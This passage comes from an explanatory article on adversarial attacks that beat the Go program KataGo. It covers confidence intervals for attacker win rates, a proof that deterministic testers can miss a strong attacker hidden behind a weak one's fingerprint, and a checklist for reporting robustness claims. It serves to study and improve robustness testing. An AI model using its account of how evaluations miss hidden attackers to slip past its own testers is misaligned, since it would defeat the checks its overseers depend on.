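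A more direct test would keep the convolutional network and replace self-play. Tseng and colleagues mention methods that train against a population of strategies, as well as DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego by approximating a Nash equilibrium. If a KataGo-style network trained in one of these ways evaluated rings correctly and withstood new attacks, that would be strong evidence that ordinary self-play is a cause of the vulnerability.

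In May 2024, KataGo's developer began to release larger networks, which the team did not attack because its modified code could not run them. KataGo has since gained transformer networks, which AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes in *Transformers are here* as significantly stronger for the same amount of search, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. These claims are about ordinary playing strength, not resistance to attack. Given how the experimental transformer fared, the new design is no reason to assume that the ring flaw has gone. But the win rates from 2024 don't prove that it remains, so each new network needs to be tested with its own adaptive attacks.

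### How many games are enough?

A win rate is an estimate from a limited number of games. The cyclic adversary won 36 of 50 games against KataGo at ten million visits, or 72%. The exact 95% confidence interval, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from the lowest to the highest true win rate that is reasonably compatible with this result. If $X$ is the number of wins in 50 games, the two ends $p_L$ and $p_U$ satisfy

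$$P(X\ge 36\mid p_L)=0.025,\qquad P(X\le 36\mid p_U)=0.025.$$

This gives 57.5% and 83.8%. The Wilson interval, a common approximation, gives 58% and 83%. The adversary's lead over this version of KataGo could be anywhere from about 53 to 285 Elo points, so fifty games are too few to estimate the lead precisely. Estimating the win rate to within three percentage points would take about 1,070 games if the true rate were near 50%, which is impractical when each move takes over an hour.

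A defender usually wants to show that an attacker's win rate is close to zero. After $n$ games without a single win for the attacker, the upper end of the interval is

$$p_U=1-0.025^{1/n}.$$

That is 7.1% for 50 games, 1.8% for 200 and 0.37% for 1,000. The gift adversary's 200 straight losses to the May 2024 network are therefore compatible with a win rate of almost 2%. A 2% chance of losing is trivial in a friendly game, but it is enough for an attacker who can play thousands of games and needs only one win.

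These intervals assume the games are independent. If the victim and adversary keep repeating nearly the same game, a thousand games may contain little more information than a few dozen. The intervals also assume the researcher didn't choose the adversary based on these same results. If a researcher tests 20 saved versions of an adversary over 50 games each, and every version has a true win rate of 50%, there is about a 71% chance that at least one wins 31 or more. The researcher could then report a win rate of 62% or higher for an adversary that only breaks even. Testing the chosen version on new games removes this bias.

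The same problem affects the choice of a defended network. For each round, Tseng and colleagues chose a version of the victim with a high win rate, but they also preferred a version if the ones just before and after it in training did well. This made them less likely to pick one that had won by luck.

### Agreement on every test

Even perfect results on a fixed set of tests leave a gap that no confidence interval covers. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) prove two results about this gap in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, which studies simulated contests between attackers and defenders of computer networks. Measuring how one attacker does against one defender takes many runs of a slow simulator, so they measure some pairings and predict the rest.

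The predictions can use a short summary of each policy, called a fingerprint. To make one, the method shows the policy a fixed list of probe states $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_P$ and records the average and the spread of its outputs $\mu_\pi(\xi_p)$:

$$\varphi(\pi)=\big[\operatorname{mean}_p\mu_\pi(\xi_p),\ \operatorname{std}_p\mu_\pi(\xi_p)\big].$$

Two policies can have the same fingerprint and completely different payoffs, because the fingerprint depends only on behaviour in the probe states, while the payoff depends on behaviour in every state the game can reach. If we keep any policy's outputs in the probe states and change what it does elsewhere, its fingerprint stays the same, but its payoff against a fixed opponent can become anything that behaviour elsewhere can produce. This assumes only that the range of possible policies is wide enough to allow such changes, which is reasonable for large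 neural networks.

Recording more than an average and a spread would not help, because the two policies give identical outputs on every probe. For example, a tester who probed only the broken-ring version of the 11×11 position would find that the transformer evaluates it well, but would learn nothing about the version that differs by one stone.

The second result concerns testers who choose each new test in the light of earlier results. Suppose that the tester follows a deterministic rule based only on fingerprints and past results, and has a limited budget. Lanier and colleagues construct a case in which the rule misses the one attacker that matters:

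1. Give the rule a pool of attackers that includes many copies of a weak one.
2. Run the rule and find a copy that it never tests. If the pool is large enough for the budget, there is one.
3. Replace this copy with a strong attacker that has the same fingerprint.
4. Run the rule again. It receives the same fingerprints and the same results as before, so it makes the same choices and misses the strong attacker.

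A larger budget doesn't reduce the harm from this mistake unless it is large enough to test everything. Random tests avoid the problem because nobody can predict which attacker will go untested. Lanier and colleagues' method therefore uses part of its budget to test random pairings.

Random testing is guaranteed to succeed only in the long run. If one attacker in 1,000 is dangerous, a random test of 100 of them misses it 90% of the time. Playing ordinary Go games is an even less efficient way to look for the ring flaw. Wu has estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. At a rate of exactly 0.1%, a set of 1,000 games has a 37% chance of containing no such ring, and even if one appears, the opponent has to know how to exploit it.

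These are worst-case results, and nobody deliberately hid KataGo's flaws from its testers. But training against a known set of attacks has a similar effect, because it removes the flaws that the set reveals and may leave others untouched. Good results on that set are then weaker evidence about the rest of the agent's play. This is another reason to keep some attackers out of the defence's training, as Tseng and colleagues did with their two separate adversaries.

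Lanier and colleagues also prove a bound that remains valid when some pairings are untested. The bound assumes that every untested option earns the highest possible payoff. If a team had tried six of ten listed attacks on a Go program, it would count the other four as wins until someone tried them. The guarantee would still cover only those ten attacks.

### What a robustness claim should report

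A claim that a game-playing agent is robust should therefore include the following:

- The exact agent: the network, its search, the rules and any settings that affect passing or resignation. One such setting decided whether the passing adversary could beat v9 as Black.
- Its ordinary strength after the defence. Tseng and colleagues estimate that v9 is 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, which still leaves it far above any human.
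- The attacker's access to the agent and total computation, including what it cost to train the adversary from which the attack started.
- Every attack that the team tried, with its starting point and whether it trained against the defended agent. At least one adaptive attacker should come from outside the family used in the defence.
- The failed runs, with their full training curves and the reason for stopping each one, plus a run of the same method against an agent known to be vulnerable.
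- The number of games and wins at several levels of search, with confidence intervals, from games that played no part in choosing the attacker or the agent.
- The worst result over all the attacks, since an average would reward a team for adding weak ones.
- The kinds of attack and position that nobody tested.

A claim of robustness should include its limits, for example "No adversary from these six runs won more than 2% of its games at 4,096 visits." Another team can check that claim and try to beat it, which they couldn't do if the claim were only that the agent is robust.
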